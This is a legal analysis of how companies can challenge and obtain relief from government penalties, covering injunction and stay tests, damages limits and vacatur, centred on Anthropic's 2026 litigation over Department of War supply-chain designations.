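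Winning the right to sue can take years. Michael and Chantell Sackett filled part of their lot in Idaho with earth and rock to build a house. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency said the lot contained protected wetlands, ordered them to restore it, and refused them a hearing. The government said they could face penalties of up to $75,000 a day for defying the order. Lower courts ruled that the Sacketts could not challenge the order until the agency sued to enforce it, and the agency could choose when to do that.

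In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the EPA's order was final and that the Sacketts could challenge it immediately. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress had not designed the law for "the strong-arming of regulated parties into 'voluntary compliance'" without judicial review. The ruling came more than four years after the order. The Sacketts won the underlying dispute about their land in 2023, when the case returned to the Supreme Court.

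*Axon v. FTC* (2023) began when the Federal Trade Commission challenged Axon's purchase of a competitor. Axon argued that the commission's in-house judges were unconstitutionally protected from removal by the President. Lower courts told it to finish the commission's proceedings and then appeal. The Supreme Court let Axon go straight to a district court, because the harm it alleged was having to go through an illegitimate proceeding, which an appeals court could not undo even if it later overturned the result.

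The *Axon* ruling is narrow. The justices were deciding whether Congress had implicitly barred district courts from hearing a challenge to the agency's structure, and they stressed that the ordinary expense of defending a case does not justify skipping the usual review process. In section 1327, Congress expressly barred district court review and provided direct review in an appeals court. *Axon* would probably be of little help to a supplier that says an official misjudged the risk the supplier poses.

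These cases help most when there is time between the threat and the penalty. Drug makers could ask for a ruling before anyone prosecuted them. Anthropic had only three days, and it would have had trouble suing in that time because a spoken ultimatum is hard to present as a final decision. Once the bans began, the right to sue did not stop the losses unless a court also granted interim relief.

### Threats without an order

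Officials may also pressure a company's business partners instead of giving the company an order. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban a book or punish a seller, but it sent notices listing books it considered objectionable to Max Silverstein & Sons, the distributor for several publishers in most of the state. In the notices, the commission thanked the company in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what the company had done, and Silverstein withdrew the books.

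The distributor had little reason to risk prosecution over a few titles, so four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court let them sue even though the notices had gone to the distributor, and held the scheme unconstitutional. The claim that the commission only gave advice did not save the scheme, because people don't lightly ignore an official's veiled threats. The Court also said it had tolerated advance restraints on publication only with "an almost immediate judicial determination" of whether they were valid. Rhode Island had provided no court review before the books were taken off sale.

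The Court returned to pressure on third parties in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that in 2018 Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later urged the banks and insurers she supervised to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the association. The Court unanimously held that her conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may not use their power over a third party to punish a group's speech, though they may criticise the group and try to persuade others to stop doing business with it.

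To tell persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's words, tone and power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The official and the third party hold much of this evidence, and both may prefer to keep it private. The justices ruled six years after the alleged meeting, and only on whether the case could go ahead.

Anthropic cited both rulings in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. Its case was easier to prove than the rifle association's in one way, because Hegseth had made his demand to contractors in a public post. But he could have achieved much the same result without the post. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Department has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to hire those that kept working with Anthropic. A contractor that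 lost work this way might never learn why, and Anthropic would have no decision to challenge in court.

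## When will a court suspend a penalty before deciding the case?

A judge must rule on a request for interim relief before the evidence has been fully tested. Refusing may leave a company to suffer harm from a penalty that later proves unlawful, while granting the request may force the government to tolerate for months a risk it was entitled to remove. American courts use one four-part test for preliminary injunctions and a similar one for stays. In spring 2026, Anthropic met the test for an injunction and failed the test for a stay within two weeks.

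### Two four-part tests

The Supreme Court set out the test for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy was using powerful sonar in training exercises off southern California, and environmental groups argued that the sound injured whales and other marine mammals. Lower courts ordered the Navy, among other things, to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy and held that a plaintiff must show that:

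1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, tips in its favour;
4. the injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm because the groups had a strong case, but the Supreme Court required that harm be likely. It then ruled for the Navy without deciding whether the groups would probably win, because the need for realistic training outweighed any injury they might have shown. A plaintiff with a strong case can therefore lose on the last two parts of the test alone.

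The test for stays comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian who said he would face persecution at home, asked an appeals court to suspend his deportation while it reviewed his case. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the applicant has made a "strong showing" that he will probably win, whether he will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. When the government is the opponent, courts combine the last two under either test because they treat the government as representing the public.

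The difference between a stay and an injunction mattered to Nken because Congress had set a very strict standard for injunctions against deportation, and the Court held that that standard did not apply to stays. For a company trying to escape a penalty, the difference usually matters little in practice.

*Nken* also shows how much a finding of irreparable harm can depend on assumptions about what happens later. The Court said deportation was not automatically an irreparable harm, partly because the government had said it helped people return if they won their cases. In 2012 the Justice Department admitted it had overstated this practice.

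### Weighing one mistake against the other

In *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978), the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that judges should try to minimise the irreparable loss of legal rights that an early mistake would cause. Under this standard, a company's losses count only to the extent that it had a right to avoid them. If the government lawfully excluded the company, a judge who let the exclusion stand made no mistake, even if the lost contracts hurt the company.

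Judge Richard Posner put this idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A judge should grant interim relief if:

*P* × *R* > (1 − *P*) × *G*

*P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning. *R* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses relief, and *G* is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of winning that justifies relief:

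*P* > *G* ÷ (*R* + *G*)

Suppose a department excludes a software supplier, and the final ruling is six months away. The judge thinks the supplier has a 60% chance of winning. Without relief, the supplier will lose $30 million that it can never recover. Suspending a lawful exclusion would cost the department $20 million. The expected cost of refusing relief is $18 million (0.6 × $30 million), and the expected cost of granting it is $8 million (0.4 × $20 million), so the judge should suspend the exclusion. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

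| Situation | *R* | *G* | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of granting | Chance of winning needed | Result at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $30m | $20m | $18m | $8m | 40% | Grant |
| Supplier can recover $25m later | $5m | $20m | $3m | $8m | 80% | Refuse |
| Department is fighting a war | $30m | $100m | $18m | $40m | 77% | Refuse |
| Order lets the department stop using the software but protects the supplier's other business | $20m | $5m | $12m | $2m | 20% | Grant |

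The last row shows why an order's scope matters. The narrower order saves the supplier less money, but it costs the department so little that even a fairly weak case would justify it.

If both sides' losses build up steadily, deciding the case in half the time halves *R* and *G*. The chance of winning needed to justify relief stays the same, but a wrong decision about relief does less harm.

Posner offered the formula as an aid to judgment, not a new legal test. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented, thought it made a decision that depends on judgment seem more precise than it is. No judge can put a reliable dollar figure on a disrupted military operation or on criticism that people were too frightened to publish. The formula also lets a strong case make up for modest harm, whereas *Winter* requires the plaintiff to satisfy every part of its test. Federal appeals courts still disagree about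 how much of this trade-off is allowed after *Winter*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, kept a version of it, while the D.C. Circuit has left the question open.

Some judges think predictions about who will win should play a smaller role. In the Fourth Circuit's *PFLAG, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Judge DeAndrea Benjamin wrote that interim relief exists to preserve a court's ability to grant a useful remedy at the end of the case. She cited the legal scholar Samuel Bray, who criticised courts for reducing the inquiry to a "one-factor test" about the merits. In her view, a court must sometimes deny interim relief to the side that is probably right, because waiting will not cause that side irreparable harm.

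### The injunction in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the *Winter* test on 26 March. She found that Anthropic would probably win its claims that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and broken the law on agency decisions.

Lin also found several kinds of irreparable harm. Ninth Circuit precedent treats a continuing violation of constitutional rights as irreparable in itself. Anthropic was losing customers' goodwill and the chance to compete for federal work, and it could not recover its financial losses from the government. Lin also considered Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings an immediate danger, because the government had refused to promise not to enforce it.

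The government focused on the risk that a hostile supplier would sabotage an AI model inside national security systems. Lin gave this no weight because her order did not require the Department to keep using Claude there. The government also asked her to make Anthropic post a bond, money to cover a defendant's losses if an injunction turns out to be wrong. She found no evidence of such losses and set the bond at $100.

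Lin did not use Posner's formula, but in its terms she considered *G* close to zero, largely because her order left the Department free to change suppliers. With *G* that low, even a moderate chance of winning would have justified relief, and she thought Anthropic's case was strong.

In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused the government's request to put the final ruling on hold for seven days. By then the injunction had been in force for almost five months, and the government had not identified any harm from it. This suggests that Lin was right to put a low value on *G*. But the section 4713 designation remained in force, so this is little evidence of what would have happened if the courts had suspended every measure.

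### The refusal in Washington

On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit applied the *Nken* test to that second designation. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not try to predict the answers. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but found the amount unclear.

The judges gave much more weight to the Department's interests. The United States was in a major military conflict, and they thought a stay would force the armed forces to prolong their dealings with "an unwanted vendor". They also pointed to the Department's reliance on Anthropic for updates and to the earlier dispute over military uses of Claude. Trust had broken down so far that Amodei had publicly called the Department's account of the dispute "just straight up lies". The judges also said that courts do not lightly override the military's judgment on national security.

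The court can be criticised for comparing the harms without considering who was likely to win. If Anthropic had a 95% chance of winning, refusing relief would make sense under Posner's formula only if wrongly granting a stay would do at least 19 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one. The judges may have thought the harms were that unequal, but they did not explain how they would have treated an overwhelming case. In their defence, the Supreme Court did much the same in *Winter*, another case about military readiness. The judges in Anthropic's case also expedited it because they said the company had raised "substantial challenges", though the final ruling still took another 170 days.

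It is also unclear how much a stay would have required of the Department. The military already planned to keep using Claude for months while it moved to other suppliers, and a court can suspend a penalty without making the government buy anything, as Lin's order did. A stay could have constrained the Department more in its dealings with contractors, because without section 4713 it would probably have needed another legal basis for keeping Claude out of the work they did for it.

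### Why the two courts disagreed

*Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rulings do not conflict on the law, because the courts applied different tests to different measures. It attributes the D.C. Circuit's refusal partly to the stricter standard for stays, set out in *Nken*. That standard can explain only a little of the refusal, because it is stricter mainly in requiring a strong showing that the applicant will win, and the D.C. Circuit never reached that question.

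The measures themselves explain more of the difference in results, which AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* attributes partly to the two statutes. Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a threat to contractors' unrelated business, as well as a designation. The section 4713 designation was more closely tied to the Department's own purchasing, and the D.C. Circuit noted that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

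Timing also mattered, because Lin's injunction had been in force for six days when the D.C. Circuit ruled and had already lifted the wider bans. A stay would have spared Anthropic less harm than it would have in early March, while the possible harm to the military was just as large. A company that splits its case between two courts may weaken its second request by winning the first, although Anthropic could not choose where to challenge each designation.

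Even so, Lee and colleagues are right that the judges weighed the same dispute very differently. Lin saw probable constitutional violations that also discouraged other people from speaking about AI safety. The D.C. Circuit weighed one company's financial interests against the government's needs during a war.

### Does holding firm count against a company?

Anthropic told both courts that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly. The D.C. Circuit replied that the company had not shown "that its speech has been chilled" during the lawsuit, that is, that fear of the penalties had made it say less. The judges therefore treated the continuing harm as financial. But Judge Lin wrote that Anthropic did not have to show that it had "succumbed", because the legal question was whether the penalties would silence "a person of ordinary firmness". The government did not dispute that they would.

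If only people who fell silent could get interim relief, officials could punish their most determined critics without much fear of an early court order. But interim relief is meant to prevent harm while a case is pending, and someone who speaks as freely as before may not be losing any speech in the meantime. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. United States* (1991), the D.C. Circuit had already asked for evidence that officials were threatening or impairing speech when the plaintiff sought relief.

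Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a company that publicly keeps its promise weakens its claim to early relief. Giving in would not help, because officials would then have little reason to maintain the penalty and the court might have nothing left to suspend. The company could try to show partial damage, such as staff cancelling talks or lawyers blocking a publication, but this would reveal that the pressure was working.

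This disagreement probably did not decide either case. In Washington, Anthropic's unrecoverable losses were enough to establish irreparable harm. Evidence that the company had gone quiet would have strengthened its case, but the judges gave the military conflict so much weight that they might well have refused relief anyway. In San Francisco, the due process violation and the lost business would have supported an injunction even if Lin had required proof that Anthropic had gone quiet.

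In the Washington ruling, the judges cited Amodei's remark about Anthropic's rise in the App Store when they assessed the company's financial losses. Lee and colleagues overstate the remark's role when they say the judges used it to discount the claim of chilled speech.

The question would matter more if a company's financial losses were small or recoverable, because lost speech might then be the only irreparable harm. It would also matter if a court had already given the company some protection. In the summer the government told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic did not need a permanent injunction because it "continues to speak freely" and investors valued it more highly than before. Judge Lin answered that this reflected the protection of her preliminary injunction. Under the government's argument, a company could be denied lasting protection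 because a temporary order had prevented the harm.

A supplier that keeps its limits without talking about them publicly might have to rely on due process and purchasing law, without the free-speech claim that was central to Anthropic's case. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to sell for certain uses is not speech in itself, although Anthropic could still win by showing that officials had punished it for what it said. In March, Lin did not decide whether the Constitution protects statements made only in private negotiations.

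### Two Chinese companies that won early relief

Courts have suspended the Department's national security decisions before. On 14 January 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration, the Department added the smartphone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung to a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". Under a presidential order, Americans would soon have to stop buying shares in companies on the list and later sell any shares they held.

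Xiaomi sued on 29 January, and Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction on 12 March, 42 days later and 57 days after the listing. The Department had relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on a state award to its founder for services to Chinese socialism. Contreras found that this evidence fell well short of showing military control. He also doubted that the security interest was compelling, because the Department had not used its power to list such companies for almost twenty years.

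Luokung waited until 5 March to sue and won its injunction from the same judge on 5 May, 61 days after suing and 111 days after the listing. Waiting seven weeks to sue lengthened the delay but did not defeat the company's claim to urgent relief.

Both companies waited longer than Anthropic did in San Francisco, where the injunction took effect 34 days after the first announcements. Despite the longer wait, Xiaomi still got useful protection, because its injunction came three days before the ban on buying its shares was due to start on 15 March. A penalty with a built-in waiting period gives a court time to act before the main legal effect begins. It does not prevent all the damage, though, and Xiaomi's shares fell by about a tenth when news of the listing broke.

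These two cases show that a court can look closely at a national security label early in a lawsuit, even when the company is foreign. They are weaker evidence of how a court would treat a military supplier. Suspending the listings let Americans keep investing in Xiaomi and Luokung but did not require the military to use either company's products. Contreras could therefore protect the companies with little burden on the government, much as Lin did with her narrower order.

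### Relief for the company that sues

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people beyond the plaintiffs in a case. Several judges had issued injunctions blocking President Trump's order restricting citizenship for children born in the United States, and these covered everyone in the country. Under the ruling, judges may go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief.

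The ruling does little to weaken an injunction for a company that the government has singled out. Lin's order protected only Anthropic. It covered 17 agencies because the President had told all of them to stop using Claude, and Anthropic needed protection from each. She left out the Executive Office of the President because there was no evidence that it had acted to carry out the ban.

That order does not, however, protect another developer with similar limits. If the Department threatened that developer with a designation, it would have to bring its own case, present its own evidence and wait for a ruling. It could cite Lin's reasoning, but a district judge's ruling does not bind other district judges. *CASA* also affects challenges to general policies. If a supplier sued over Hegseth's memorandum requiring "any lawful use" clauses, an injunction might excuse that supplier while the policy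 still applied to its competitors.

The Court left open other ways to get broad relief. Thirteen days after *CASA*, a judge in New Hampshire provisionally allowed a class action for children affected by the citizenship order and blocked the order for the whole class. AI developers would find this harder because there are few of them and their contracts differ, but a trade association can sometimes sue for its members. The justices also did not decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

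Later that summer, the Court made interim relief harder to get in disputes about government money. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), it let the government cancel research grants while the case continued. A majority thought challenges to the cancellations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money afterwards. A supplier that asks a district court to restore a cancelled contract could be sent there too. Anthropic avoided much of this risk in San Francisco by challenging the bans without asking the judge to make the government buy Claude.

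The government can also lose the benefit of *CASA* by waiting. In the case before the Fourth Circuit, a judge issued an injunction in March 2025 that barred agencies from withholding funds from medical providers that offer gender-affirming care to patients under nineteen. The injunction reached well beyond the plaintiffs. The government asked the trial judge to suspend or narrow it a month after *CASA*, but did not ask the appeals court until April 2026, and the appeals court refused. Judge Benjamin, joined by one of the other two panel judges, explained that a party that puts up with an order for more than a year cannot convincingly call it an emergency.

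Courts consider how quickly a company asks for relief. Anthropic sued ten days after the bans were announced. A company that spent months trying to negotiate an end to a penalty before suing could weaken its claim to urgent protection.

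## What does a company get back if it wins in the end?

Interim relief protects a company only once it takes effect, and some companies never get it. A final victory can remove a penalty and bar officials from repeating it, but American law rarely requires the government to pay for the damage done in the meantime.

Suppose a department excludes a software supplier in March and a court annuls the exclusion in September. By then the supplier has lost $30 million:

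- $2 million that the department owes for finished work;
- $6 million in profit expected from the rest of the department's contract;
- $20 million in profit from private customers who left because of the exclusion;
- $2 million in legal fees.

### Money already lost

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented in several statutes, each for particular kinds of claim. The main argument for immunity is that Congress, not the courts, should decide how to spend public money. Another is that officials might hesitate to act on a real danger if they feared a huge bill for every mistake.

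The supplier would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to have the exclusion set aside, but that law only allows suits for "relief other than money damages". An order to pay does not always count as damages. In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), the Supreme Court let a state recover Medicaid payments because it was asking for the very money it said federal law entitled it to. In *Department of the Army v. Blue Fox* (1999), an unpaid subcontractor tried to claim money the Army still held for the project. The Court unanimously refused because the claim was, in substance, for compensation for a loss.

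The supplier can sue for the $2 million in unpaid bills in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. That court hears claims for money based on a federal contract or on a law that requires the government to pay. The constitutional guarantees of free speech and due process do not count as such laws, so the supplier cannot win compensation there by proving retaliation.

The $6 million is harder to recover. Federal contracts usually let the government cancel at any time, but it must pay for finished work and the cost of winding down. The contractor loses the profit on unfinished work unless it can prove that officials cancelled in bad faith, and judges demand very strong evidence of that. Anthropic's agreement with the Department of War was less standard, so its own terms matter more. The Department could also spend up to $200 million under the agreement but had not promised to spend that much.

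The supplier's largest loss is the $20 million from private customers. If a competitor had driven them away with false accusations, the supplier could sue for defamation or for interference with its contracts. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for many wrongs by its employees, but it excludes both of these claims. The supplier would also struggle to argue that the government had taken its property. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the company because the government had taken the steel and not the company's contract.

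Suing the responsible official is hardly more promising. If a company sues an official for defamation over something done as part of the job, a 1988 law makes the United States the defendant, and the claim fails for the reason above. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages under the Constitution from narcotics agents who had searched his home without a warrant, but it has approved no new kind of constitutional damages claim since 1980. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper alleged that a border agent had prompted a tax audit of him in revenge for a complaint. All nine justices agreed that he could not claim damages for retaliation. Presidents are completely immune from damages for their official acts.

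Federal law allows damages claims against state officials, but qualified immunity often protects those officials. It applies unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The National Rifle Association won unanimously in the Supreme Court in 2024 in its suit against Maria Vullo, a state regulator, but a year later an appeals court held that she had qualified immunity.

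The government may have to pay a winner's legal fees if its position was not substantially justified. But a company normally qualifies only if it is worth no more than $7 million and has no more than 500 employees.

The supplier can therefore count on recovering about $2 million of the $30 million it lost, or $8 million if it also proves bad faith. Anthropic's three collapsed deals resemble the supplier's lost private customers, and winning in court in San Francisco did not compensate Anthropic for them.

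Immunity helps a company's case for interim relief, because losses it can never recover count as irreparable harm. But the company may have to post a bond in case the judge wrongly grants an injunction, and nobody posts one to cover the company's losses if the judge wrongly refuses.

### Two courts for one dispute

A company that wants both its money and a change of policy may have to go to two courts. In February 2025 the Department of Education cancelled grants for training teachers. Eight states sued, and a federal judge in Boston temporarily ordered the government to keep paying. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend that order. The majority thought the states were probably trying to enforce a contractual duty to pay money, which they would have to do in the Court of Federal Claims.

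The majority also thought the states could wait for the money. The states had said they could keep the programmes running, and they could recover the money later if they won. The majority reasoned that if the states closed the programmes instead, they would be responsible for the resulting harm. A company with large reserves might face the same argument if it asks a court to restore a cancelled contract.

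That August, the Supreme Court split *NIH v. APHA*, a dispute over cancelled research grants, into two parts. Four justices would have left the district judge's whole ruling in force for the time being, and four would have suspended all of it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on each part. She thought the district court could review the policy guidance behind the cancellations, but that claims over the grants themselves belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A researcher could therefore prove that the policy was unlawful and still have to file a new case in that court to recover the grant.

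A company may not be able to challenge the policy and sue for money at the same time. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim if the company already has a suit pending elsewhere over substantially the same facts. A company that challenges the policy first may have to wait years before claiming its money, though it generally has six years to file. If it goes to the Court of Federal Claims first, that court can rarely order an agency to change its conduct.

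Both Supreme Court decisions were preliminary, and the justices could still change which disputes belong in which court. For now, the government has a good reason to describe a dispute about its conduct as one about money, because arguing over the right court takes time even if the company wins that argument.

### Annulling a penalty or sending it back

When a court finds that an agency broke the law, it usually vacates the agency's decision, which strips the decision of legal effect. A judge can instead choose remand without vacatur, which requires the agency to reconsider the decision but leaves it in force in the meantime.

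Judges decide whether to annul a flawed agency decision or leave it in force by weighing how serious the agency's errors were against how much disruption annulment would cause, given that the agency might later reach the same decision lawfully. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited a 2012 environmental case in which an appeals court left a flawed decision in force because annulling it could have caused regional blackouts.

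A company that wins in court can still wait a long time for relief if the court remands without vacatur, which means it sends the decision back to the agency but leaves it in force. In 1999 the State Department listed the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) as another name for the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), an exiled opposition group on its list of foreign terrorist organisations. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the groups should have had notice and a chance to respond, but it left the listings in force because of the risk to national security.

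The PMOI won again in 2010, after the Secretary of State had refused to take it off the list and hadn't shown it the unclassified evidence before deciding, but the D.C. Circuit again left the listing in place. Nearly two years later the State Department still hadn't made a new decision, so the judges gave it four months and warned that they would otherwise annul the listing. The department removed the group in September 2012, more than two years after the second win. The court's caution was understandable, since the PMOI had a violent past and a mistaken annulment would have let it raise money in the United States while the department corrected its procedure.

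Hesai, which makes laser sensors, got a similar result in August 2026. The D.C. Circuit found the Department's procedure unfair but did not annul the "Chinese military company" label.

The government asked Judge Rita Lin to do the same with the section 3252 designation and with Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, but she refused. She wrote that in the NCRI, PMOI and Hesai cases the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors, which an agency can fix by following the right steps. Hegseth had no power to impose his ban, and Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, so following the right steps could not make either measure lawful. A company that wants to be free of a penalty therefore needs to show that the agency could not lawfully have imposed it, not just that the agency made a procedural error.

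### The ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, breached section 3252 and failed to give genuine reasons for the designation.

Much of this depended on timing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department prepared its factual case one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and issued the designation within two more. The government cited a Supreme Court case in which an official had also started with a preferred result, but the agency in that case had already considered the question once and then spent six weeks reconsidering it.

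The government's explanation also changed. In a sworn statement dated 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. His next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk of future updates. Lin took the change as a sign that officials had chosen the penalty before looking for reasons. The Department may instead have learned more about how Claude works and dropped a mistaken fear, but in that case it penalised the company before finding out.

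Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled against it on one claim involving five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that the agencies had made final decisions.

The judge annulled the designation and Hegseth's ban. She also granted an injunction, because annulment alone would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the President's order or retaliating in some new way. The penalties had by then been suspended for months, but the government still defended them and refused to promise not to reinstate them. It had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that reinstatement would cut the company's revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100%.

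The injunction protects Anthropic's future business, but it does not make former customers come back. The government can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Thayer (2026) criticised the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, agreed that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker one for banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

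### The ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The case depended on a few words in sections 3252 and 4713. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit set it out, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to, among other things, "deny" its function.

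According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority used the ordinary dictionary meanings of "manipulate" (to skilfully arrange, operate or control something) and "deny" (to decline to grant or allow something). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the product in a way that denies the user some of its functions. The judges did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but they held that its motives were irrelevant.

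Anthropic had argued that it cannot access Claude once the military has installed it. The majority answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department can't use old versions for ever. The judges also relied on the dispute over the overseas operation, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael had written in his memorandum that the dispute raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding.

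The statute allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every major contractor. This gives officials wide discretion, because examining each use will nearly always be slower and more expensive than a complete ban.

The majority held that any error in failing to give Anthropic advance notice had become harmless. The Department sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth confirmed the exclusion on 3 June. Since Anthropic had made its case and lost, it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. Lin had found that the procedural errors under section 3252, which the government admitted, were not harmless. Under the majority's approach, an agency benefits from a slow lawsuit, because it can offer the missing hearing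 while the case is pending and then argue that nothing is left to correct. A hearing before the same official, three months after he had publicly called his decision final, is also a weak substitute for one held before he decided.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it saw no link between Anthropic's speech and the exclusion. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that the Department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Department also kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" because most of the same post was about access to Claude.

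The timeline is good evidence that speech alone did not provoke the Department, but weaker evidence that speech played no part. Anthropic announced its final refusal publicly before the exclusion, which could have been a response to the refusal, the announcement, or both. The timeline also explains the removal of Claude from military systems better than it explains the government-wide ban, which was not before the D.C. Circuit. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but the two courts drew different conclusions about the motive for the penalties from much of the same evidence.

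### The dissent and the petition for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not discuss free speech. In the excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), she compared the majority's meaning of "manipulate" to turning a doorknob or pressing a gas pedal. She accepted that the word can mean this, but thought it had a narrower meaning in the statute because of the words around it. It ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret a general term in light of the specific ones listed with it. In her view, it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

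She also argued that, under the majority's reading, a company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being called a national security threat itself. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary when statements by Congress showed it had other threats in mind.

The majority's reading still has support in the text. Congress had already limited section 3252 to adversaries when it chose the broader words "any person" in 2018. The listed acts include extracting data, with no mention of a bad motive. An unexpected refusal may also harm a military customer, whatever the supplier intended. But unexpected refusals are a reason to worry about how Claude behaves, and Anthropic had disclosed the two usage limits long before the dispute.

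On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also argues that the Department skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings and with Lin's. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic also warns that American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

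What Anthropic gets back would depend on which argument wins. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the exclusion would fall outside the statute and the judges would probably annul it. If Anthropic won only on notice, the NCRI, PMOI and Hesai cases suggest that the exclusion might stay in force while the Department reconsidered it, and Hegseth has already reconsidered it once.

### One penalty annulled, another in force

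By late September, the courts had left the government's measures in this position:

| Measure | Final ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation, without due process | Lin granted an injunction against carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic | Beyond his powers | Annulled |
| Section 3252 designation | Outside the statute, retaliatory and poorly reasoned | Annulled |
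| Section 4713 designation | Lawful, by two votes to one | In force |

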